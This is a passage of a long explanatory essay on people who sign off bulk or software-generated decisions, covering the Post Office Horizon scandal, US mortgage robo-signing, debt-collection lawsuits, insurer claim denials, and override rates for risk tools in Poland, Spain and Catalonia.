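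In emails published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry, solicitors agreeing a flow chart for the court proposed wording under which a reported dispute "should suspend collection of the debt". Fraser found that suspension had not worked for the lead claimants. One department told Stubbs that it had suspended recovery, but the Post Office kept demanding the money. The company could not show the court the result of any investigation into her complaint or that of Elizabeth Stockdale, another lead claimant.

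An internal flow chart from 2012 shows why investigations made no progress. Staff were to ask the subpostmaster for the specific day and time of the alleged fault. If she couldn't give them, staff were to say that they could not take the matter further until she did. But she usually discovered a shortfall only when she closed the accounting period, up to five weeks after the transaction that had caused it.

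The claimants' barrister called the result a "debt trap". When subpostmasters disputed a shortfall, the Post Office still treated it as a debt, and at best gave them time to pay, usually through 12 months of deductions from their income. If another shortfall appeared during those months, they could not have a second repayment plan. This happened to Stockdale, and the Post Office had also told her in writing not to settle any more sums centrally. She therefore had to find the cash immediately or fail to close the accounting period. The Post Office suspended her in May 2016.

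Between April 2013 and June 2018 the Post Office suspended 626 subpostmasters. It ended the contracts of 407, reinstated 150, and had not decided the other 69 cases when its witness made his statement. These figures cover suspensions for every reason, including real dishonesty. But suspended subpostmasters lost their income at once. When the Post Office decided whether to dismiss them, it considered whether they were willing and able to repay the shortfall, so someone who maintained that she owed nothing was more likely to lose her branch.

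Subpostmasters had little practical ability to refuse a disputed figure. They lacked the information to judge it and had no way to reject it on screen. If they refused to close the accounting period, they could not open their branch the next morning. They might have had only a few hours to consider a correction. They also had more to lose than most employees who sign off automated decisions, because leaving could mean giving up a business they had bought, and the Post Office would still pursue them for the debt.

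### The ruling on signed statements

The Post Office relied on an old rule that an agent's account of money she has handled for her principal binds her unless she can prove that it contains a mistake. If both sides have agreed the account, it becomes a "settled account", which courts will rarely reopen. The Post Office argued that a subpostmaster was its agent and that each Branch Trading Statement was her account, so if a statement showed a debt, she would have to prove that it was wrong.

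The rule makes sense when an agent keeps her own books. She knows what she received and spent and her principal doesn't, so it would be unfair to make him prove what happened in her shop. The Post Office also had good reason to want reliable accounts, since it left large amounts of cash with thousands of people, some of whom stole. With Horizon, however, the Post Office designed the accounts and had access to the underlying records, while the subpostmaster, who was supposedly the author of the account, could see only part of them.

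The judge accepted that subpostmasters were agents for some purposes and had a duty to account, but he held that this duty came from their contracts, not from the general law of agency. The older contract required accounts "in the form prescribed by" the Post Office, and the newer one referred to a manual that required Horizon. A subpostmaster who followed those instructions had to include amounts she disputed. Because the Post Office prescribed a form with no room for disagreement, it could not treat the completed form as her agreement.

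He gave the example of a statement that includes £3,000 of disputed items, which would look exactly like one that the subpostmaster fully accepted. Suppose Horizon calculates that a branch should have £25,000 in cash, but the subpostmaster counts £22,000. She rings the helpline to say that nothing is missing and the system is wrong. She still has to open the next day, so she settles the £3,000 centrally and signs. In another branch with the same figures, the subpostmaster remembers paying a customer £3,000 too much. He accepts that he owes the money, presses the same buttons and signs an identical statement. The Post Office then bills both of them for £3,000. Only the helpline's call log might show that she had objected.

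Under the Post Office's rule, the first subpostmaster would have to find the mistake in Horizon's records. She can't do that, so she would lose even if the whole £3,000 was a Horizon error. The judge said that such a burden would require her "to perform the impossible". An unexplained shortfall was one whose cause she couldn't find, and asking her for the date and the product still required her to trace that cause. He held that for any period in which she had reported a problem to the helpline, in whatever words, the statement was not a settled account and she did not have to prove it wrong. The Post Office would have to prove the debt with other evidence.

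The judge also gave two alternative answers in case a higher court disagreed. If the statements were settled accounts, it would be unconscionable not to reopen them for those periods. If subpostmasters did have to prove something, they needed only to show, from the call logs or their own evidence, that they had contacted the helpline.

In 2007 the Post Office had won a case on this kind of account against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, whom it had sued for about £25,800. Castleton, who had no lawyer, had signed his accounts and accepted that his entries were accurate, but he said that Horizon had created the shortfall. A Fujitsu specialist testified that she had found no evidence of a problem. The trial judge called it an "inescapable" conclusion that the system had worked properly and the loss was real. Fraser declined to follow the decision because nobody at Castleton's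 trial had argued about who should bear the burden of proof or explained that Horizon had no way to record a dispute.

According to a draft of the Post Office's grounds of appeal, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the ruling would apply to all 11,000 serving subpostmasters and stop the company relying on the truth of their monthly statements. Another draft from the Inquiry's collection lists the status of those statements among the points to appeal. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2019.

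The company's warning made the ruling sound broader than most of the judge's wording. He tied the protection to periods when the subpostmaster had contacted the helpline. Someone who had rung five times, learned that it made no difference and stopped would have a weaker case for the later periods, although she had no more information or choice than before. Courts can check whether a subpostmaster contacted the helpline, and the distinction is fair to a company that can't investigate an objection it has never heard, but it is hard on people who had already got no help from the helpline.

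The ruling also depended on these contracts. The benefits officer doesn't hold her agency's cash or owe it accounts as an agent, so citing the judgment would not be enough to defend her if her employer disciplined her. She could use part of its reasoning, that a signature is weak evidence that a person agreed if the form gave her no way to disagree. The judge left open whether Horizon had caused any of the shortfalls. In a second judgment, in December 2019, he found that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office settled the claim that month for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

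### False accounting

A subpostmaster who could not pay a shortfall, and was afraid to settle it centrally, could still close the period by recording in Horizon that she had made the shortfall good in cash, without putting any money in. Horizon's cash figure was then higher than the cash in the branch, so at the next closing she had to enter a false total. A Post Office security manager told the court that this was a typical way for a fraud to begin. An honest person might also do it if she hoped the error would correct itself.

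False accounting is an offence under the Theft Act 1968, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant dishonestly falsified an account, or used one she knew to be misleading, in order to make a gain or cause someone a loss, but doesn't have to prove theft or trace the money. An auditor could find a shortfall by comparing the cash in a branch with the total on the subpostmaster's last signed statement. The evidence looked the same whether she had taken the money or was covering up a loss that existed only in Horizon.

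In England and Wales the Post Office investigated and prosecuted these cases itself. It charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. In 2007 she pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office did not pursue the theft charge. It had made clear that it would not accept a plea that blamed the Horizon computer system. Her guilty plea then helped make Horizon's figures appear accurate.

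In April 2021 the Court of Appeal decided 42 appeals together in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It quashed 39 of the convictions, many of which followed guilty pleas. Those 39 prosecutions had depended on Horizon being reliable, and the Post Office had neither investigated the system properly nor disclosed what it knew about the faults. The judges held that the defendants could not have had a fair trial. They also made the much rarer finding that prosecuting the defendants at all was an affront to the public conscience. The other three appeals failed because the evidence against those defendants did not depend on Horizon.

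The court criticised how the Post Office had tried to prove its cases, but it did not hold that a false cash total is lawful if the subpostmaster felt she had no choice. The Post Office had treated a shortfall on a screen as a real loss and left the defendant to show otherwise, while withholding material that might have helped her. Fraser had rejected the same reversal of the burden of proof in the civil case. He also held that a subpostmaster who had reported a dispute was not "deliberately rendering" a false account when she completed the statement as her contract required. That reasoning fits a disputed sum that she settled centrally better than a cash total she made up, so the criminal appeals mattered more for people who had made up totals.

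Appeals were slow, and many people never brought one. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without individual appeals. The Scottish Parliament passed a similar law shortly afterwards.

### The public inquiry

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found in Volume 1 of its report that some Fujitsu employees knew before the national installation that Horizon could show losses that were "illusory rather than real". It also found that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make such errors. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" until that version went out of use in 2010.

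According to the inquiry, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that had not occurred. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and Williams expected hundreds more. Some had lost tens or hundreds of pounds, while others had gone to prison, become bankrupt or fallen seriously ill. Families attributed some suicides to what had happened. Williams estimated that about 7.5% of those prosecuted were acquitted, and he described the effect of prosecution on them as invariably disastrous.

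The inquiry can't decide whether anyone is civilly or criminally liable. Volume 1 deals mainly with the human impact and compensation, and Williams left the evidence about who knew what to later volumes. The 10,000 eligible claimants include people who paid small shortfalls without complaint, so that number doesn't show how many tried to refuse.

Legal remedies came late for nearly all the affected subpostmasters. When Fraser ruled in March 2019, subpostmasters had been approving Horizon's figures for about 19 years, and the Post Office had last brought prosecutions based on those figures in 2013. Some people died before a court cleared them. Branches still use a version of Horizon. Williams began the inquiry assuming that this version was far more robust than the earlier ones, but after hearing from Fujitsu and from subpostmasters who use it, he wrote that the assumption might no longer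 be wholly justified.

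## Lawsuits over documents and denials signed in bulk

The subpostmasters' signatures put them in debt to the company that supplied the computer system. In the United States, mortgage companies, debt collectors and health insurers have had people sign documents in bulk that cost outsiders money: homeowners facing foreclosure, consumers sued over credit card debts, and patients whose insurers refused to pay for treatment. Some of these signers handled more than 400 cases in a day, the quota invented for the benefits officer. But most of the penalties fell on the organisations and the people who ran them.

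### Mortgage affidavits

In about half of US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. An employee states under oath, in an affidavit, that the borrower owes a certain sum and that the employee knows this from the lender's records. If the borrower can't dispute the facts, the judge may rule without a trial. In 2010, several employees admitted in pre-trial testimony that they had signed thousands of these affidavits. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* uses "robo-signing" to mean having a few people sign large numbers of these documents.

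Jeffrey Stephan led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, which became Ally Financial. He described his work in *Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), given for a Maine District Court case against a homeowner, Nicole Bradbury. Outside lawyers uploaded an affidavit with the figures already filled in, and his staff printed it, stamped his name on it and brought it to him. He compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow balance with the company's computer records, signed the affidavit, and handed it back for a notary to stamp in his absence. He did not read the other paragraphs or check that the exhibits were attached, although he was swearing that they were.

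Stephan signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, and accepted that he might have signed 10,000 a month in late 2009. He estimated that an affidavit took him "five to 10 minutes". At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, while in an eight-hour day he had 72 seconds for each. Some were deeds and mortgage assignments, which may have taken less time, but he said he used the same procedure for every kind of affidavit.

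He was better placed to refuse than many signers because he had worked in foreclosures since 1992, he could see the figures, and his pay did not depend on how much he signed. He believed he was following company procedure. Nobody at the deposition asked what would have happened if he had sent a folder back.

An affidavit exposes its signer more than the benefits officer's approval does in one respect, because someone who swears that she has checked a file knows whether she has, while the officer can't tell which of her 400 debts are wrong. HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), an inquiry by the US housing department's watchdog, reports that Ally announced in September 2010 that it had found a procedural error, and in October that it had found no inappropriate foreclosures so far. Even if every borrower owed the money,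 the sworn statements about what Stephan knew were still false.

HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) draws on interviews with 22 signers. Some had signed as many as 600 documents a day, and most checked only that their own names were typed correctly. Wells Fargo had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation", which carried no duty except signing. One had previously worked in a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. The bank gave the signers no training until October 2010. The investigators also examined 14 loan files and found that a robo-signer had signed the affidavit in every one, though the sample was too small to give a rate for the whole bank.

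Several of these signers told the investigators that they had raised concerns about swearing to facts they had not verified, and had warned senior managers that they could not handle the workload. In March 2008 the bank cut the time for processing affidavits from between five and seven days to one or two. Documents now arrived at 9 a.m. and had to be signed by noon, and signers were encouraged by email to set aside 30 minutes a day for the job. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign, which left about 18 seconds for each.

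To prove that her department was understaffed, one middle manager began a two-week trial in which she and her team read and verified each affidavit before signing it. Her superiors noticed the backlog within days and told her to stop the "unauthorized study" and go back to signing without reading. The investigators don't report that anyone lost a job for refusing, so the consequences of an outright refusal are unknown. But after the trial, the bank's managers could hardly claim they thought the signers had time to check.

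Other banks worked at a similar pace. According to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*, one Bank of America manager signed about 8,800 documents a month in the summer of 2010, and the bank expected staff to process as many as 50 an hour, which is also 72 seconds each.

### The 2012 settlement and the few prosecutions

In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with Ally, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. A federal court approved it that April. Most of the value was relief for borrowers, such as reduced loan balances and refinancing, rather than cash. Borrowers who had lost their homes and who filed claims received about $1,480 each.

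The settlement left prosecutors free to bring criminal charges, and signers evidently took that risk seriously. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General, when the Justice Department tried to compel testimony from 18 Ally employees, a lawyer for each of them objected under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Such an objection is not an admission of guilt.

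Prosecutors convicted very few people. The best-known was Lorraine Brown, who had run DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders. She admitted to a scheme in which her staff signed other people's names on more than a million documents between 2003 and 2009. A federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison in 2013. DocX's parent company, Lender Processing Services, paid $35 million under a non-prosecution agreement. Brown had organised forgery, whereas Stephan had signed his own name under a system that others could see. In Nevada, a grand jury indicted two supervisors on more than 600 counts in 2011, but a judge later dismissed the case.

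Stephan does not appear to have faced charges. In 2011 Maine's highest court condemned affidavits like his but upheld the trial judge's decision not to find anyone in contempt. But he became the public face of the practice. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* names his testimony as the trigger for the scandal, which led to a joint investigation by the attorneys general of all 50 states. That notoriety is a real harm to an employee, but a much smaller one than the signers' lawyers had feared.

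### Lawyers who signed debt lawsuits

A lawyer's signature on a lawsuit is supposed to mean that she has judged the case worth bringing. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bars debt collectors from falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. Courts have read this to require that a lawyer whose name appears on a demand be meaningfully involved in deciding to send it.

At least one signer has been held personally liable under this rule. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld an award of only $1,000 against a lawyer who let a collection agency print his signature on about a million letters a year. He had approved the standard wording but not looked at the debtors' files. He could easily have refused to let the agency use his signature, so the judgment is a sound example of liability for a signer.

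The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, later applied the same idea to whole law firms. In CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates* (2014), it alleged that a Georgia firm had filed more than 350,000 debt lawsuits in five years with between 8 and 16 lawyers and hundreds of other staff. The alleged process went as follows:

1. Support staff decided which accounts were worth suing over.
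2. Staff and an automated system established the dates of the contract and the last payment, and checked for bankruptcy and expired time limits.
3. Staff worked out the amount owed, drafted the lawsuit and placed it in a mail bucket.
4. A lawyer checked it for spelling and grammar and signed it. The firm expected this to take no more than a minute.

According to the CFPB, the firm directed one lawyer to sign about 138,000 of these suits in 2009 and 2010, an average of 1,300 a week. Even working 40 hours a week on nothing else, the lawyer would have had less than two minutes for each suit. Checking facts would have required more people or fewer suits, and the firm's owners controlled both staffing and the number of suits.

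The CFPB did not identify that lawyer. The individuals it sued were the three partners who owned the firm. It said they directed the firm's operations and had approved the practices. The firm strongly denied the allegations, according to Fox Business' *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sues debt collection firm for mass-produced law suits*. When the CFPB announced a settlement, it reported that the court had refused to dismiss the case in July 2015 and had held that lawyers must meaningfully review the facts before they sue.

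The firm and its partners agreed to pay $3.1 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016). Each was liable for the whole sum, and none could accept reimbursement from an insurer or anyone else. The order also requires more of the responsible lawyer, who must do four things before signing and filing a suit: log into the consumer's account, review original documents, use reliable methods to confirm that the debt is still enforceable, and certify that the suit complies.

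These requirements meet the test of information, since a lawyer cannot lawfully proceed without the documents. They also give her a written reason to refuse a suit. But the order sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't stop the firm from dismissing a lawyer who rejects too many suits. It applies to employees who have notice of it, so the court could also sanction a lawyer who falsely certifies a review.

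### The four-second review

Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey firm, filed hundreds of thousands of debt lawsuits between 2009 and 2014 using an automated preparation system. The firm's website listed 19 lawyers and more than 280 employees, according to American Banker's *CFPB Charges Debt Collection Firm over Robo Lawsuits*. In 2016 the CFPB found that lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm and two named partners agreed to pay $1 million, and New Century, a debt buyer that used the firm, agreed to pay $1.5 million. Under the CFPB's *Stipulation* (2016), the two partners can't discharge the penalty in bankruptcy.

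The firm replied that it disagreed and had settled to move on. In insideARM's *Pressler and Pressler Offers Response*, it pointed out that the regulator had not ordered compensation for consumers or invalidated any judgments. This is a fair point about proven harm, but consumers rarely defended the suits, so the firm's high success rate is weak evidence that they owed the money.

A private lawsuit produced more detailed evidence about one signer. The law firm Pressler & Pressler had sued a consumer, Daniel Bock, after its lawyer Ralph Gulko approved the complaint. According to *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler LLP* (2017), computer records showed that Gulko had the file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. At four seconds each, the batch would have taken about 45 minutes. Even over an eight-hour day, the reviews would have averaged only 43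 seconds each.

Those ten rejections show that Gulko could say no and did. He was also a qualified lawyer with a professional duty not to file baseless claims. He had much more authority and freedom to refuse than a Wells Fargo clerk, although the court records don't establish whether the firm would have accepted 100 rejections a day.

In his 2014 ruling in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, the judge did not object to automation, writing that the Act "does not mandate drudgery". He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review a lawyer must give, but held that a four-second scan was not enough. The judgment was against the firm, the only defendant.

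On appeal, some judges doubted that the standard was realistic, and one called it Kafkaesque. In July 2016 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court to decide whether Bock had suffered the kind of harm that let him sue, according to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again* (2017). The district judge again ruled for Bock in May 2017. He later rejected the firm's new expert evidence and its free speech argument, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Rejects Debt Collector's Bid for Second Bite at the Apple* (2017).

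The CFPB continued to bring such cases. It accused a New York firm, Forster & Garbus, of filing suits without meaningful involvement by its 10 or 11 lawyers, and proposed an order that would impose a $100,000 penalty and require the firm to drop suits it could not support. The regulator had once proposed a rule listing steps that would count as meaningful involvement, but it left them out of the final version in 2020. Lawyers therefore still don't know how long a review must take, beyond the fact that four seconds is too short.

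### Cigna's PxDx process

In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica on a process at the health insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that qualify each one for payment. Software compares the codes on a claim with that list. If the codes don't match the list, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, doctors it employs to decide whether care was medically necessary. The reporters found that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

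Internal records showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. A doctor working at that speed handled the batch as a single item, so the average does not measure how long she thought about any one patient.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, that the process doesn't use artificial intelligence, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. The timing of the review answers part of the criticism, since a patient can't be denied a test she has already had, but she may have to pay the bill. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't affect whether the doctor made a decision.

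One denied claim suggests that reading the file could change the result. Cigna refused to pay about $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. The test had revealed a deficiency, and an outside reviewer eventually ruled that it was medically necessary. A Cigna document estimated that only about 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

The report does not establish what would have happened to a doctor who insisted on opening the files, but evidence from another part of Cigna is suggestive. Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had prepared, told ProPublica in a story published in 2024 that managers tracked doctors' speed on a dashboard and threatened to fire her for being too slow. Cigna replied that it expected thorough, independent reviews and did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

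Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. The ruling relied partly on the wording of the insurance plans, which gave decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors whose names were on the denials.

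### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The program based its estimate on records of earlier patients. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the estimate, and had later tightened the target to 1%.

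For a predicted stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is less than five hours. A care coordinator who thought such a patient needed two more days would miss the target by a wide margin. If the company measured her average across many patients, she could offset the extra days only by having other patients leave early.

The targets applied to coordinators, who dealt with the patients and nursing homes, but a physician made the formal decision to stop paying. The coordinators were therefore under more direct pressure to follow the prediction than the physician who signed, and the targets might already have shaped the file the physician received. A law that applies only to the final signer would not address the pressure on coordinators.

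Families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family alleged that the insurer stopped paying after less than three weeks of therapy, leaving them to pay more than $12,000 a month for his care. The families also alleged that UnitedHealth disciplined or fired employees who departed from the predictions, whether or not a patient needed more care.

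The complaint puts the program's error rate at over 90% because that share of appealed denials was reversed. The reversals show that many of the appealed denials were wrong, but the rate can't be applied to denials that weren't appealed. The families themselves say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest.

UnitedHealth says that its medical directors, not nH Predict, make coverage decisions, using Medicare's criteria. It describes the program as a guide to the help a patient may need. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and bad faith because the policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not decide whether the staff targets existed or whether physicians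 deferred to the program.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Many states had required a doctor to review medical denials long before PxDx became known. Those laws are likely one reason Cigna's process ended with a doctor, since software alone could have issued the same denials. Requiring a doctor to sign did not by itself mean that the doctor reviewed the case.

The newer laws are more specific about what the clinician must do. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, and must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Since September 2025, Texas has forbidden automated systems from making such adverse decisions, even in part. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage,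 the private plans at issue in the UnitedHealth case, also require a suitably qualified clinician to review a denial before the insurer issues it.

Arizona comes closest to having a rule written for signers. It already required medical directors to sign the written denial when they refused advance approval for a treatment. A law in force since mid-2026 also requires them to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A director who signed PxDx-style batches without reviewing each case would plainly break that law.

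These laws deal with information and, to some extent, authority. None of the three states sets a minimum time per case, limits how many denials a doctor may sign in a day, or protects a doctor whose employer punishes her for being slow. The laws mainly target insurers, and in California a health plan's wilful violation can be a crime.

A doctor who signs a denial could still have to answer for it to her licensing board. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court considered a Blue Cross medical director who had refused to approve gallbladder surgery. The patient had the operation anyway, and her gallbladder turned out to be diseased. The director argued that he had made an insurance decision, but the court held that it was a medical one and that the medical board could investigate him. The board had issued only a letter of concern. A law requiring clinicians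 to use their own judgment makes such cases easier to bring, and a clinician would need evidence of her workload to defend herself.

Patients have less reason to sue her for money. For most employer-provided insurance, federal law limits a patient to recovering the unpaid benefit, and in 2004 the Supreme Court blocked attempts to claim additional damages under state law.

### Where the penalties fell

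| Cases | What the signature meant | Time per item | Evidence on the cost of refusing | Who paid or went to prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage affidavits | The signer had checked the loan records | About 72 seconds at GMAC; 18 seconds for some at Wells Fargo | Wells Fargo ignored complaints and stopped a trial of real review | Five mortgage companies and DocX's parent; the head of DocX |
| Hanna and Pressler | A lawyer had judged the suit worth filing | A minute or less at Hanna (alleged); four seconds for Bock's | Little; Gulko rejected 10 suits in a day | Two firms, five partners and a debt buyer |
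| PxDx | A doctor had found the care unnecessary | 1.2 seconds (reported) | A threat of dismissal for slowness, reported in another team | No liability established by the 2025 ruling |
| nH Predict | A physician had decided that cover should end | Unknown | Discipline and dismissal of coordinators (alleged) | No liability established by the 2025 ruling |

These cases count against the idea that legal penalties fall on whoever signs. The partners who paid at Hanna and Pressler had controlled the staffing and the volume, and Brown went to prison for a scheme she had designed. The clearest example of someone who only signed and still had to pay is the lawyer in *Clomon*, who was as free to refuse as anyone in these cases.

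The injured parties here were outsiders, which probably explains much of the difference from Horizon. A homeowner or a regulator has good reason to pursue the bank, which has the money and can change the process, and signers are more useful as witnesses. In Horizon, the Post Office owned the accounts and demanded the money, and it prosecuted the people who had signed the accounts.

Regulators chose their targets by control over the process and ability to pay, not by whether a signer could refuse. The main enforcement actions penalised neither Gulko, who could reject suits and did, nor Wells Fargo signers who had no relevant training and whose managers ignored their objections. The cases settled without a ruling on what each signer could have done.

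These lawsuits also provide little evidence of how employers treat signers in private. A warning or dismissal seldom reaches a court unless the employee sues or talks to a reporter. The penalties that became public, in Day's account and the allegations against UnitedHealth, were for working too slowly or departing from a prediction. Neither included a penalty for approving a decision that turned out to be wrong.

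## Records of how often signers overrule the system

Ralph Gulko, the lawyer in the *Bock* case, rejected 10 of the 673 lawsuits he reviewed in a day, an override rate of 1.5%. A careful lawyer with well-prepared lawsuits might reject just as few. The judge knew the review was hurried because the firm's computers had also recorded how long Gulko kept the file open.

A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate, that the reviewer isn't checking the cases, or that refusing is too hard for them. Suppose officers at three agencies each review 400 cases a day and reject 20, or 5%. The rate could have a different explanation at each agency.

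| Officer | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews carefully | 16 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Rejects cases at random to look diligent | 80 | 4 | 16 | 76 |
| Spots every error, but her manager disciplines anyone who rejects more than 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

The override rate is more useful when the error rate is also known, because together they show the largest share of errors a reviewer can have caught. If 20% of outputs are wrong and she rejects 5% of all outputs, she has caught at most a quarter of the errors. Review times would help identify an officer who rejects at random, and a record of what happened to people who refused would help explain why another stops at 20 rejections.

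Organisations rarely publish full records of how often signers overrule the system. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) propose surveying people who work with AI about how often they override it, and observing them at work. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that scarce time, performance incentives and approval from superiors can make it rational to rely on the system. If he is right, a low override rate may reflect working conditions more than the reviewer's diligence.

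### Job centres in Poland

The Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support had one of the lowest published override rates. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results in early statistics. In later figures, corrections were below 4%. Clerks were short of time and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had to justify a category only when it differed from the computer's.

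The official override rate left out some disagreement. The software calculated each category from 24 answers, 16 of which advisers entered while interviewing the unemployed person. Some advisers chose answers that would produce the category they wanted. No override was recorded in these cases, so the adviser appeared in the file to have agreed with the software.

Nobody can work out how many people were put in the wrong category, because the ministry had not designed the formula to predict who would find work. It had adjusted the scores to put about 60% of people in the middle category and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. In January 2018 HIIG, a German internet research institute, reported that the actual shares were 2% in the category for people closest to finding work, 65% in the middle and 33% in the category that received the least help. An adviser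 could judge that a category didn't suit a person, but there was no measured outcome to check whether she or the computer was right.

In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. This makes it hard to read an override rate of 1% as a sign that staff trusted the system, though the answers came from offices rather than individual advisers.

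In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system used. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The ruling concerned who could make the rules, so the court did not have to decide whether advisers had been free to disagree.

### Police officers and VioGén

In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire with her answers. A program called VioGén uses them to calculate the risk that she will be harmed again, and her level of police protection depends on the result. Officials said police accept the rating about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star.

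That figure may be old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the same percentage to a study from 2014. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm-auditing foundation Eticas, also gives 95%. These sources may agree because they repeat one measurement.

AlgorithmWatch describes the officer's power as a power to raise the score if she sees a higher risk. The remaining 5% are therefore increases, so the rate doesn't measure how often officers thought a rating was too high. Spain's Interior Ministry counts more than five million evaluations since 2007. If the rate held throughout, that is still about 250,000 refusals in which officers raised the score.

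According to figures published by the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. These are not ordinary error rates, because some women correctly rated as low risk will still be harmed. Protection also changes the outcome, so a woman with a high rating may stay safe because of that rating. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. The review looked only at women who had died, so it can't show what share of low ratings were mistaken, but it does show how much an officer's decision not to raise a score can matter.

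Eticas claims that officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked. In its audit, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Eticas acknowledges that its sample of victims and lawyers was not representative. Neither group could observe an officer's workload very well. The ministry called the findings statistically insignificant because they rested on 31 interviews. This is a fair criticism of the sample, but the ministry had turned down Eticas's offers of a free internal audit, according to the same database. The ministry could test the claim about overwork by comparing overrides with the number of cases on each shift.

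In 2025, Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which removed the lowest risk rating, "negligible". Officers therefore no longer have to decide whether to overrule that rating.

### Prison staff in Catalonia

RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, harm themselves, attack others or break the terms of temporary release. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter their findings into the program, which calculates a risk level. Euronews (2024) reports that RisCanvi directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022.

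AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes about 750 daily users, of whom around 100 are "validators" who decide whether the calculated risk level fits the information in the file. Jordi Camps, an official responsible for rehabilitation, said that their decision matched the program's in at least 95% of cases, but did not say how many decisions this covered. Staff supply the answers from which the program calculates the level, so some agreement is likely even if the validators review every file properly.

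More is known about this system's accuracy than about that of most others. A study of 410 prisoners released temporarily in 2010 found that it had given a medium or high rating to 77% of those who reoffended and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of prisoners rated medium or high did not reoffend. Eticas puts that share at 42.7%, but its figure appears to be the share of non-reoffenders who had been rated medium or high.

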